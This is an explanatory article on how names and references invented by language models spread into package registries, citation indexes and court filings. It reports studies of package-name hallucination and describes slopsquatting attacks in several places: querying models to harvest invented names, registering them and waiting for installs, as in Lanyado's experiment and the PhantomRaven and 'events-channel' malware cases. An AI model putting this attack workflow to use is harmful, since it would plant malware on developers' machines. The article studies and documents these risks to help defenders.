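# How Identifiers Invented by Language Models Become Entrenched in Registries, Databases and Court Records

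## What is a fabricated identifier, and what happens when someone looks it up?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and most coding assistants, sometimes write names and reference numbers for things that do not exist, such as a software package, a journal article with a plausible title, or a court decision. A *fabricated identifier* is a name, number or reference that a language model produced and that pointed to nothing at the time. Many never leave the conversation in which they appeared, but sometimes a stranger registers the package name, later papers copy the reference, or a database lists it. *Entrenchment* is the process by which a fabricated identifier gains records, repetitions or content that make it look real and make it hard to remove.

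Whether an identifier is fabricated depends on whether it referred to anything when the model produced it. A dead web address may once have worked, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate such links from addresses that never existed. A package name that a model invented in March is still fabricated even if a package with that name exists by April. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) points out that people were citing works that were never written, which Tay calls ghost references, long before chatbots, through typing errors, careless copying and the merging of two similar papers into one.

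### Identifiers, registries and indexes

An identifier is a short string that stands for one particular thing. Programmers use package names to fetch reusable code. Typing `pip install` and a name downloads and installs the Python package with that name. Publishers attach a DOI (digital object identifier) to a journal article so that a link to it keeps working after the article moves. Lawyers cite a court decision by where it is printed.

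A *registry* is a system that determines which identifiers exist and what each one points to. PyPI, the Python Package Index, does this for Python packages, npm does it for JavaScript, and Crossref is one of several agencies through which publishers register DOIs. *Resolving* an identifier means returning the thing it names. According to IANA's *Namespace Registration for Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* (2023), a reader looks up a DOI by putting `https://doi.org/` in front of it. The server at that address retrieves the DOI's record and, if the record contains a web address, normally redirects the reader there. About 275 million DOIs existed in 2023.

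An *index* is a searchable list compiled from documents by a person or program. Tay, a librarian, explains that software builds a citation index by collecting a set of works, extracting their references, trying to match each reference to a work in the collection, and counting the matches. When a reference matches nothing, an index can drop it or turn the reference itself into an entry. Google Scholar, the best-known index of academic work, creates an entry. According to its *Search Help*, a result marked [citation] is a work that other scholarly articles cite but that Google has not found on the web. Such a *stub record* is often legitimate, as with an old book that exists only in print. But it exists because another document mentioned the work, whereas a registry record exists because someone registered it.

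The rules for registering an identifier differ a great deal. Almost anyone can register a name on the package registries PyPI and npm. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that an email address is enough and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The first person to upload under a name gets it. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, that person keeps it even if someone else's project of the same name, developed elsewhere, becomes far better known. But PyPI's maintainers block certain names in advance for security reasons, and they remove malware and empty packages uploaded only to hold a name. npm tells developers to avoid names spelled like those of existing packages.

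A DOI consists of a prefix, a slash and a suffix. An organisation must join Crossref to get a prefix there, though small organisations can go through a sponsor. The member then composes its own suffixes. Nobody can request a particular prefix, because registration agencies assign them in sequence, according to the DOI Foundation's *Operating Procedures*.

Case citations are different again because nobody applies for one. The numbers come from where a real decision is printed. William & Mary Law School's *How to Find a Case with the Citation* gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), which begins on page 483 of volume 347 of *United States Reports*. This is a *reporter*, a series that prints court decisions in order of date. The Georgetown Law Library explains that the same numbers retrieve the case from Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of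 American law.

| Identifier or entry | What brings it into being | Can a stranger do this for an invented one? |
|---|---|---|
| Package name (PyPI, npm) | The first upload under that name | Yes, unless the registry blocks the name |
| DOI | Registration by the organisation that holds the prefix | No |
| Case citation | A court's decision and its place in a reporter or database | No |
| Google Scholar entry | A document found online, or in some cases only a mention in other documents | Indirectly, by citing it |
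| Wikipedia reference | An edit to an article | Yes, any editor can |

### Why a model writes identifiers that lead nowhere

A language model learns from a large body of text which strings tend to follow which others. Unless a developer has connected it to a search tool or database, it has no list of packages or papers to consult. According to *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), when someone asks such a model for citations, it combines likely author names, likely titles and well-known venues. The result looks right because references have a rigid format. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found citations that combined real-sounding surnames from the right field, a respectable journal and a title close to that of an existing paper. Each detail was plausible on its own, but no publication matched all of them.

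DOIs are just as easy to imitate. Crossref's *Constructing your identifiers* includes a sample from the American Physical Society, `10.1103/PhysRevLett.88.088302`, which contains a journal abbreviation, a volume number and an article code. A model trained on many such DOIs can write another with a different volume and code, and nothing in the new string shows that it is fabricated. The DOI Foundation's handbook chapter *Numbering* calls a DOI an "opaque string" from which nobody should infer anything. DOIs also lack check digits, the extra digits that let software catch a mistyped credit card number without looking it up.

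Package names are made of meaningful words, so a model can more easily invent a plausible one. The open-source developer Nesbitt gives the example of a request for code that reads YAML, a common format for configuration files. A model might answer with `import yaml_parser`, and the name is sensible whether or not anyone has published a package under it.

The more general explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has processed enough text rarely misspells. Birthdays follow none, and knowing a thousand of them is no help with the next person's. Kalai and colleagues connect this to a sorting task. Suppose someone used the model's own probabilities to sort valid statements from randomly chosen errors. Then:

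err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model's output is an error, and err_iiv is the share of statements that the sorting gets wrong (iiv stands for "Is-It-Valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible-looking statements that are valid and erroneous, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first phase of training. So where valid and erroneous statements are hard to tell apart, and the erroneous ones far outnumber the valid ones, a model that fits its training text well will still write errors.

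The last digits of a DOI are close to the birthday case because they are more or less arbitrary, and well-formed strings that nobody has registered vastly outnumber the registered ones, so |V| / |E| is near zero. Errors are also more likely when a fact is rare in the training text, as an obscure paper's DOI is. If a fifth of all birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the theory predicts that a model fresh from that first phase will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier work indicating that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make things up about it.

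A model could avoid fabricating an identifier by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of how developers grade them. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### Three lookups on the first day

One example is the package name `pyyamlplus`, which *Names Can Hurt* (2026) lists among the names that models suggested and that PyPI did not have. It resembles PyYAML, a real and popular package. If a programmer accepts the suggestion and types `pip install pyyamlplus`, the installer, pip, looks on PyPI by default, according to PyPA's *pip install* page. PyPI returns the status code 404, "not found". Going by the wording in the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *No matching distribution found for X*, the programmer then sees an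 error ending in "No matching distribution found for pyyamlplus".

If anybody publishes a package called `pyyamlplus`, PyPI will return 200 instead of 404, and the same command will download and install whatever that person uploaded. This is a serious weakness because, as Nesbitt observes, people rarely check a package name beyond seeing whether the installation succeeded.

The 404 does not prove that a model invented the name. The name may belong to a company's private package, which the public registry does not list. Or the programmer may have taken it from correct code, since the name used inside a program can differ from the package's name. For example, code that uses PyYAML contains `import yaml`. Churilov excludes such cases before counting a name as invented.

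Crossref supplies an unregistered DOI, `10.5555/undeposited`, that can stand in for a fabricated one. A reader who pastes it into a browser after `https://doi.org/` gets a DOI Foundation error page, the same page that an unregistered DOI written by a model leads to. The lookup would succeed only if the organisation that holds the prefix registered that exact suffix, along with a description of the work. Here too the failure can have an innocent explanation. Crossref's *Where's Wal-DOI?* (2024) advises authors to check for a typing error first, and otherwise to conclude that the DOI is not yet registered. If the model's string happens to match a registered DOI, the link works but opens an unrelated article.

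In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca, and the chatbot invented a case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation describes a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, starting on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Judge P. Kevin Castel had it looked up. According to his *Order to Show Cause* (2023), neither Westlaw nor Lexis had the case, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk could find no party called Varghese since electronic filing began there in 2010. Page 1339 of that volume falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court that starts on page 1291.

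No later event can make this citation correct, because another case already occupies the page. If a court decided a real *Varghese* case tomorrow, it would get a different volume and year. But the number of documents that mention the invented case can change. Google Scholar lists the court opinions it holds, along with cases it has found only as citations in indexed opinions or journal articles. This feature is meant for older and foreign decisions that are not online.

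Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records Schwartz's testimony that he searched for the full decision and couldn't find it. "Maybe it's unpublished," he recalled thinking. "Maybe it was appealed." Castel found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith, so his account deserves some caution, but the excuse was plausible only because real decisions are sometimes missing from databases. Xu and colleagues note that no bibliographic database is complete either, so failing to find a scholarly reference doesn't prove that it was fabricated.

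This limits the usefulness of an *existence check*, a lookup that shows only whether an identifier is in a registry or index. It would reject `pyyamlplus` today but accept it once anyone uploaded a package with that name. It would also accept an invented DOI that happened to match a registered one, and the mistake would go unnoticed unless someone compared the article's title with the reference.

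### How an invention becomes entrenched

*Registration by a stranger* directly changes what a registry returns when someone looks up an invented name. It is possible for package names but ordinarily not for DOIs or case citations. *Slopsquatting* is the hostile version, in which someone registers a package name because language models tend to invent it, usually to deliver malware. (Seth Larson suggested the word to Nesbitt in April 2025, in a conversation about what might be learned from registries' logs of failed lookups.) The older practice of *typosquatting* means registering a name one or two characters away from a legitimate package's and waiting for somebody to mistype. Researchers, maintainers and registries also register invented names as harmless *placeholder packages* to keep attackers out. PyPI's policy treats an empty package as squatting, so an outsider who registers a placeholder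 there has to put something useful in it.

*Re-citation* means copying a fabricated identifier from a document that already contains it. It needs nobody's permission, so it can happen with papers and court cases as well as packages. A student may copy a reference from someone else's bibliography, or a chatbot with web search may find a page citing the nonexistent paper and treat that page as evidence that the paper exists. Tay saw a free version of ChatGPT do this. Each copy adds a result for later searches to find, and enough copies in indexed papers can produce a stub record.

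In *re-invention*, a model produces the same fabricated identifier again without having copied it from anywhere. This changes no record by itself, but two people who have never been in contact can end up with the same non-existent package or paper, which looks like independent confirmation. Correcting one document also doesn't stop a model from producing the identifier again. Slopsquatting depends on re-invention. In the attack that Churilov describes, the attacker questions a model to collect invented names, registers them, and waits for a developer to ask something similar and receive one of the same names. Whoever registers `pyyamlplus` gains very little unless the name comes up again, in another model's answer or in a document that somebody copies.

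## Why do language models invent the same names again and again?

Slopsquatting works only if models repeat their inventions, and they often do. Models from different companies sometimes even invent the same names.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reported the first systematic measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2025. Later studies still use it as their baseline. The researchers tested 16 models, three commercial ones from OpenAI and 13 open-source ones. They gave the models programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and tasks that another language model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

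The researchers compared the packages that each model recommended with lists of every package on PyPI and npm on January 10, 2024. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) named a package that the registry did not have. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open-source ones. The models invented 205,474 different names, so each appeared about twice on average. Any invented name that somebody had already registered would have counted as real, so the true rates may be a little higher.

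An average of two is weak evidence about repetition, because each model got most questions only once. So Spracklen and colleagues also tested repetition more directly on four of the models. They took 500 prompts that had led to an invented Python package and ran each one ten more times. The invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and in only some of the runs in the remaining 18%.

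The test began with answers that already contained an invention, so the 43% measures how often an invention returns, not how often one occurs in the first place. The settings may also have inflated the figure. A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses words, and most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. In their main experiment, the researchers asked for package names at 0.01, where a model almost always gives its most probable answer. If they used the same setting for the repeat test, ordinary users would probably see less repetition.

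Randomness in a model's word choices does not seem to fully explain invented names, since they persist when it is reduced. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted four models to their more probable words, the share of invented packages rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. Lowering the temperature reduced the share, but not to zero. For many questions, then, the invented name seems to be the model's most probable answer, which would explain why the model keeps giving it.

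### The names that five models share

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented names were each invented by only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models were closely related. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach only the people who used that model.

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered each question once, for a total of 199,840 responses. In the November 2026 version of the study, the share of package mentions that were invented ranges from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best models did about as well two years earlier, when GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.59%. The clearest improvement is in DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with downloadable weights. The open-source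 models of 2024 did far worse than the commercial ones, but DeepSeek V3.2's rate of 4.80% is within the range of the four commercial models, though higher than the rates of both Claude models.

Smaller models still invent package names more often than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, and on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it recommended.

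All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI and 16 for npm. Another 128 names came from exactly four of the five, so about one in ten of the 2,282 distinct invented names came from at least four models. Someone who registers one of these names can therefore reach users of several companies' products. The overlap does not show that models have grown more alike since 2024, because the earlier study included many weaker models, which may have added many one-off names.

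Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported higher figures of 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions and 127 shared names. For those versions, Churilov checked each name against a fixed list of packages from 2025, so packages registered later looked invented. For the November version, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate on the live registries, using two methods for each registry, and repeated the lookups the next day. Churilov counted a name as absent only if all the lookups agreed.

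The models had answered in April, so a package that existed in November might have been registered after the answer. Churilov therefore compared the date of each existing package with the time of the model's answer. A name counted as correct if the package was older than the answer and as invented if it was newer. About 1% of the names were inventions that somebody had since registered.

The live lookups were not the main reason the figures fell. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count dropped from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098, for these reasons:

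| Why Churilov removed the mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| The code correctly imported a real package whose module has a different name | 189 |
| The package already existed when the model answered | 51 |
| The name breaks the registry's rules, so nobody could register it | 44 |
| The checks could not settle whether the package existed at the time | 11 |
| The name was a spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |

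The same kind of mistake can distort other studies. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* found that its 24.7% would have been 32.3% if it had counted modules that come with Python as invented packages. Churilov's figures do not have this problem, but they may still be slightly too high, because the table used to match modules with packages covers only about 1,157 common ones. They may also be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the newer models could have trained on them. Churilov did not test coding agents that search a registry before answering, so none of this applies directly to them.

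### How repetition adds up

A name does not need to come up often in order to come up eventually. Suppose a model produces a particular invented name with probability p each time someone asks a certain kind of question. The chance that one answer lacks the name is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the name appears at least once is therefore

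1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. The name would appear five times on average, and 14 questions are enough to make at least one appearance more likely than not. Rarer names need more questions:

| Probability per question (p) | 10 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
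| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Churilov's 5% covers all of a model's invented names together, so p, which applies to a single name, is far smaller. The 104 shared names appeared 2,699 times in 199,840 responses, or about 26 times each on average. If each appearance was in a separate response, a typical shared name turned up once in roughly 7,700 answers to a broad mixture of programming questions. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1.3% after a hundred such questions and 99% after about 35,500, which a popular coding assistant can easily answer. For questions on the right topic, p is presumably much higher than this average.

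The formula also assumes that p stays the same from one question to the next, and the ten-run test suggests that names differ a great deal in how often they return. Suppose half of a group of names have p = 0.1 and the other half never return. The average is 0.05, but after 100 questions only about half the names will have reappeared, not the 99.4% that the formula predicts. This is not much of an obstacle for an attacker, because only the names that return are worth registering.

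Once somebody has copied an invented name into documentation or a *skill*, a file of instructions for an AI agent, the name can also recur because it is cited from there.

### Where the wrong names come from

Deleted packages explain few of the names that language models invent. Spracklen and colleagues found 12,871 packages that had existed on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were gone by January 2024. Only 133 of these packages had names that appeared among the 76,489 distinct names the models invented for Python.

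The other possible explanation is misspelling. The researchers counted the characters they would have to add, remove or change to turn each invented name into the nearest real one. The count was one or two, as in a typing error, for 13.4% of the names, and six or more for 48.6%. For a further 8.7% of the invented Python names, the model had given the name of a real JavaScript package.

A better explanation for many of the rest is that models build names from familiar parts. If real packages have names of the form A-B and C-D, then A-D looks just as reasonable, and a model can blend the two without having encountered the result. Churilov suggests that this is easier in Python, where some names are single words and others join their parts with hyphens, underscores or dots. That would fit the finding that all five newer models invented a larger share of their Python packages than of their JavaScript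 ones, by 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points. But the 2024 models showed the opposite pattern, so naming rules alone can't explain the difference between the two languages.

Confusion between modules and packages is easier to trace. A package and its module can have different names, as with PyYAML and `import yaml`. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and readers usually understand. A model that has learned from many such posts may put one of these names into an installation command, which requires the exact package name. Churilov argues that several models can pick up the same error independently because different companies train their models on much of the same public text.

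Models also extend naming conventions too far. On npm, an organisation can reserve a prefix, called a *scope*, so that only its members can publish under it. Ember, a framework for building websites, uses scoped names for modules inside its main package. These names look exactly like those of separate packages, and all five models mistook some of them for packages. Four of the 16 shared npm names are Ember modules, though an attacker cannot publish packages under them because Ember owns the scope.

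In another of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported three packages from OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software. Two of them exist, including `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. The third does not, but its name follows the same pattern of "exporter", a kind of data and a destination, so someone who knew the project's conventions could easily have guessed it.

These explanations are plausible, but Churilov did not test them, and testing them would be hard without access to the companies' training data. It is also unclear why different models invent the same names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of the 1,005 invented names that either one produced, far more than any other pair. They may have learned from the same text or generalised in the same way from different text.

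The shared names seem to be close to real ones. Of the 104, 54 are one character away from the name of a registered package, and these account for 58% of the mentions. Part of this is chance, since PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, and almost any short string will resemble one of them. When Churilov allowed a difference of two characters, 81 of the 104 matched a registered name.

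### Invented references recombine real ones

The same kind of mixing produces invented references, where it is easier to see because the parts can be traced to their sources. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, describes asking GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique. The model returned a reference to a paper that does not exist. Some of the listed authors had written a real paper together, the opening of the title came from a different real paper, and the journal was real. The rest of the title and the numbers matched nothing.

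The recombined names tend to be famous ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a reference that credited four prominent researchers in computing education with a 2023 conference paper. The four had written no papers together that year, and no paper in the proceedings starts on the page given. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of papers in four large collections, also found that invented references disproportionately credit prominent scholars. Models would produce this pattern if they tended to generate the names that appear most often in their training text.

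In Niimi's main experiment, GPT-4.1 supplied 100 references on 20 topics in computer science. Fifteen were correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. Among the papers that existed, the more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model reproduced its reference. Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,250 the model could give some references almost word for word. These thresholds are rough because they come from only 100 references by one model.

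The accuracy of titles and first authors improved at lower citation counts, while that of co-authors and journals stayed poor until a paper had about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year had no clear relation to citations. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many places, but seldom write out its volume and page numbers except in a reference list. A model may therefore remember part of a reference and generate the rest.

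Language models sometimes get even famous papers wrong. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined these titles into "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which Goodfellow never wrote. Niimi calls this *memory interference*, and it is the closest parallel to the blending of two package names.

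How often models invent references depends heavily on the model and the question. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. They found no matching title for 14.23% of DeepSeek's references, 50.92% of GPT-5's and 94.93% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan. Averaged across models, the share without a match ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. The share also rose with the date of the reference, from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025, the year whose papers models have had the least chance to learn about.

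The prompt demanded an exact number of references and ruled out an empty list, so a model that could not produce enough real references had no permitted way to return fewer. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a controlled baseline, which does not estimate what an ordinary user will see. They also checked only titles, so a reference with a real title but the wrong authors passed.

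The measured rate of invented references depends on what counts as invented. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models against three scholarly databases. Of those that failed the check, 58.3% were probably real papers with mistakes in the details, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Counting the probable matches as real cuts GPT-4o-mini's rate of invented references from 45.3% to 16.7%. The mix may differ in published work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, which classed 66% as total fabrications.

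Unlike invented package names, invented references seldom recur. Xu and colleagues gave each model a stability score, equal to one minus the ratio of distinct titles to total references. A score of zero means no title recurred. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones, and no model scored above 0.23 for invented references.

Naser found the same thing with a different method. Using databases, Naser confirmed 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs and 88.9% of those it gave in at least two. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a reference was real, as Naser confirmed 95.6% of the titles that three or more models had produced. For package names, agreement between models is much weaker evidence, as the 104 shared inventions show.

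Models repeat invented references less often than invented package names, probably because references are longer. A package name may have only two or three parts, and the programmer's question largely determines them. A reference has a long title, several authors, a journal and a string of numbers, so two attempts at the same imaginary paper will rarely match exactly. There are exceptions, such as "Education governance and datafication", a non-existent article that a number of papers cite. But if models seldom repeat an invented reference exactly, most identical copies in the literature probably come from people and software copying one another.

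## How often does someone register a package name that a model invented?

An invented package name is worth registering if models repeat it, but the attack begins only when somebody registers it. In the best measurement so far, people registered about 1% of invented names within six months, and only one of those packages has a malware record. Much higher figures also circulate. Most of the attacks that security companies call slopsquatting have other plausible explanations.

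### The attack and its name

Lanyado (2023) described the attack before it had its current name, calling it "AI package hallucination" in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* Playing the attacker, Lanyado asked GPT-3.5 how to connect a Node.js program to ArangoDB, a database. The model recommended an npm package called `arangodb`, which did not exist, so Lanyado published one. Then, playing the victim, Lanyado asked a similar question, got the same name and installed the package, which sent the computer's name and a folder path to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

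Larson suggested the word *slopsquatting* to Nesbitt in April 2025, and it caught on after Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon, according to Nesbitt's *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025). In an article of April 8, Gooding (2025) already credited Larson, who works for the Python Software Foundation, with coining the word and Nesbitt with spreading it. Nesbitt later heard someone call registries' logs of failed lookups "toxic waste", because an attacker who got hold of them would know which names to register.

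That same month, an OECD monitor of AI-related harms listed slopsquatting as a hazard rather than an incident because, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucinations Exploited to Spread Malware* (2025), nobody had yet reported any specific harm.

### A list that became public by accident

The best measurement relies on an accidental disclosure. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. The next day the list went into a public code repository by accident. It stayed public there and in an open archive until November 7, and early versions of the paper included some of the names. Because the other invented names stayed private, Churilov could test whether publishing a name makes people more likely to register it.

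Churilov fixed the groups and the main test in a written plan before looking up any names, which makes the study *preregistered*. The plan was in a private repository, so the only evidence for its date is Churilov's own statement. Live lookups in November showed which names existed by then and when each package had appeared. Churilov counted registrations made after a name's exposure began and before the November check. For unpublished names, the count started from April 30.

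| Group | Names | Registered by November 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in the paper | 13 | 1 |
| Only in the exposed list | 91 | 0 |
| Never published | 2,178 | 24 |
| All | 2,282 | 25 |

The registration rate was 1.0% for the published names and 1.1% for the unpublished ones. Half of the registrations of unpublished names came within 89 days.

Comparing these groups directly could mislead, because a name that five models invent is a better target than one that a single model produced once. For the main test, Churilov therefore compared the published names with the 128 unpublished ones that exactly four models had invented, matching them by length and by how often they came up. Matching left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones. None of the published names had been registered, compared with two of the unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9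 to +2.5).

So publication probably did not raise the rate by much, but the groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if publication had raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had tripled the rate to 3%, the chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names would still have been 0.97^87, or about 7%. It is also unclear how many attackers knew about the list, since the archive recorded only 20 downloads and one outsider had a public copy of the repository.

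Outsiders could not have registered many of the published names. PyPI's security team reviewed the longer list that Churilov had in the spring and found that only 41 of the PyPI names, fewer than half, could be registered under PyPI's rules. The 1% is a share of all the invented names, so the rate among available names is presumably higher.

### Who registered the 25 names?

Churilov did not inspect the files in 22 of the 25 packages. Of the other three, one carried malware, and npm removed it. Another is empty, and its publisher describes it as a reservation. The third has the only name from the paper that somebody registered. It is also empty, which Churilov confirmed by downloading it and listing its contents without running anything. Between one and 23 of the packages are therefore malicious, or between 0.04% and 1% of the invented names.

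Some of the 22 may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers out. Others may be ordinary projects, since models invent sensible-sounding names that a developer could also choose independently. To find out how often that happens, Churilov would have needed a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had invented.

So few people may register these names because attackers have better options. Someone who takes over an account that publishes a popular package reaches its existing users at once, whereas a slopsquatter has to wait for a model to generate the name they registered. On a June 2026 episode of the OpenSourceMalware show, which discusses a database of malicious packages, Jenn Gile reported that account takeovers made up 60 to 65% of the records added around the week of May 11. Cost does not explain the low number of registrations, since Churilov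 estimates that collecting the names cost about $1,160 in model fees, and uploading a package is free.

### Names that once carried malware

The 1% covers only registrations after April 2026. If an attacker had registered an invented name in 2024 and the package still existed when the models named it, Churilov's method would have counted the name as real.

Churilov filled part of this gap by looking up the names in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities that also lists malicious packages. Thirteen of the npm names that the models suggested belonged to packages that npm had replaced with a harmless placeholder after finding malware. Ten suggested PyPI names had malware records from before 2026, and their packages were gone. At least 23 of the names that models suggested in April 2026 had therefore once been used to deliver malware. Publishers had withdrawn another 15 npm packages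 whose names the models suggested, two of which also have malware records.

A model that answers without searching can keep suggesting a package after it has been removed from the registry, because the removal doesn't change the model and the name is still plausible. Training on malware reports and old code that mention the package may even have made the model more likely to suggest it, though Churilov did not test this. Such names are obvious targets for another attacker, especially on PyPI, where the name becomes available again unless PyPI has blocked it.

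The 23 names are weaker evidence about slopsquatting itself. The records show that somebody uploaded malware under a name that models now produce, but not that the attacker got the name from a model. An attacker and a model can arrive at the same name separately, because many attackers choose names close to those of popular packages, and more than half of the names that all five models invented are one character away from a registered one.

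### PhantomRaven and `unused-imports`

Good evidence of slopsquatting would combine two things that the best-known cases lack: a model's answer that gave the package name before anyone registered it, and some sign that the registrant used a model to find the name.

Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* described 126 npm packages that began to appear in August 2025 and were downloaded more than 86,000 times in total. Each contained a harmless script and a link to a second package on the attacker's server. During installation, npm fetched and automatically ran the second package, which collected email addresses, details of the computer and information about the developer's build systems.

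According to Koi Security, the packages' author chose names that language models invent, such as `unused-imports`. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for the code checker ESLint. A model might well drop the first part of that name, but Koi Security published no example of a model doing so. It also wrote that victims had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but it didn't show any such recommendation.

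People could easily make the same mistake, because the real plugin's instructions, which Socket reproduces, tell users that they can leave out `eslint-plugin-` when they list the plugin in a configuration file. The newer instructions on npm's *eslint-plugin-unused-imports* page still use the short form in that file. A programmer who has written `unused-imports` in configuration files for years could easily type it after `npm install`. A model could also have picked up the short form from those files, so even a record of a model suggesting the name would not prove that the model invented it. Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks* confirms that the package was malicious but calls it only "potentially" an intentional slopsquatting attack.

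Other names on Koi Security's list suggest *dependency confusion*, an older attack that exploits companies' private packages. If a company uses an internal package called `acme-utils`, an attacker can publish a public package with the same name and a very high version number. Depending on its settings, the company's installer may install the public one instead. Nesbitt says Alex Birsan used this method to get into more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting it. The PhantomRaven list includes `airbnb-opentracing-javascript`, `@gitlab-test/npm-v10` and `labelbox-custom-ui`, which look like companies' internal names. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* also found that one package had a version 99.0.0, the kind of high number used in dependency confusion.

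Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages and also used the word slopsquatting. Yet they explain many of the names as a bet on human error, namely that developers would leave out the prefix `@graphql-codegen/`. After they published, the packages' author contacted them, denied any malicious intent, and said the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to support reports to bug-bounty programmes, which pay people for finding security flaws.

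Misal and Raj objected that the packages included no notice to users about any research and that the author kept changing accounts. But they found no sign that passwords or other secrets had left anyone's computer, whereas Koi Security had reported stolen credentials. On the OpenSourceMalware show, the researcher Paul McCarty said he had tracked the author since at least 2024 and described them as a bounty hunter who relied mainly on dependency confusion.

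The author may still have taken some names from a chatbot. Nesbitt points out that the two attacks can overlap, because a model may have learned a company's private package names from leaked code or may invent a name that some company happens to use. As of December 2025, Nesbitt knew of no documented case of such an overlap.

Malware counts also include packages from bounty hunters, to whom McCarty attributed between 25 and 41% of the malicious packages that entered OSV from October 2024 to January 2025. So even the malware record for one of Churilov's 25 names does not show that a criminal registered it.

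### `events-channel` and some weaker cases

The npm package `events-channel` looks much more like a crime. According to ShieldedStack's *Top 10 malicious compromised packages 2026 05 31* (2026), it carried software for stealing cryptocurrency. Its publisher opened an account on April 23, 2026 and took 28 minutes to generate a false development history that made the project appear to date from 2011. Gile reported 168,000 downloads on June 4, when npm had still not removed the package.

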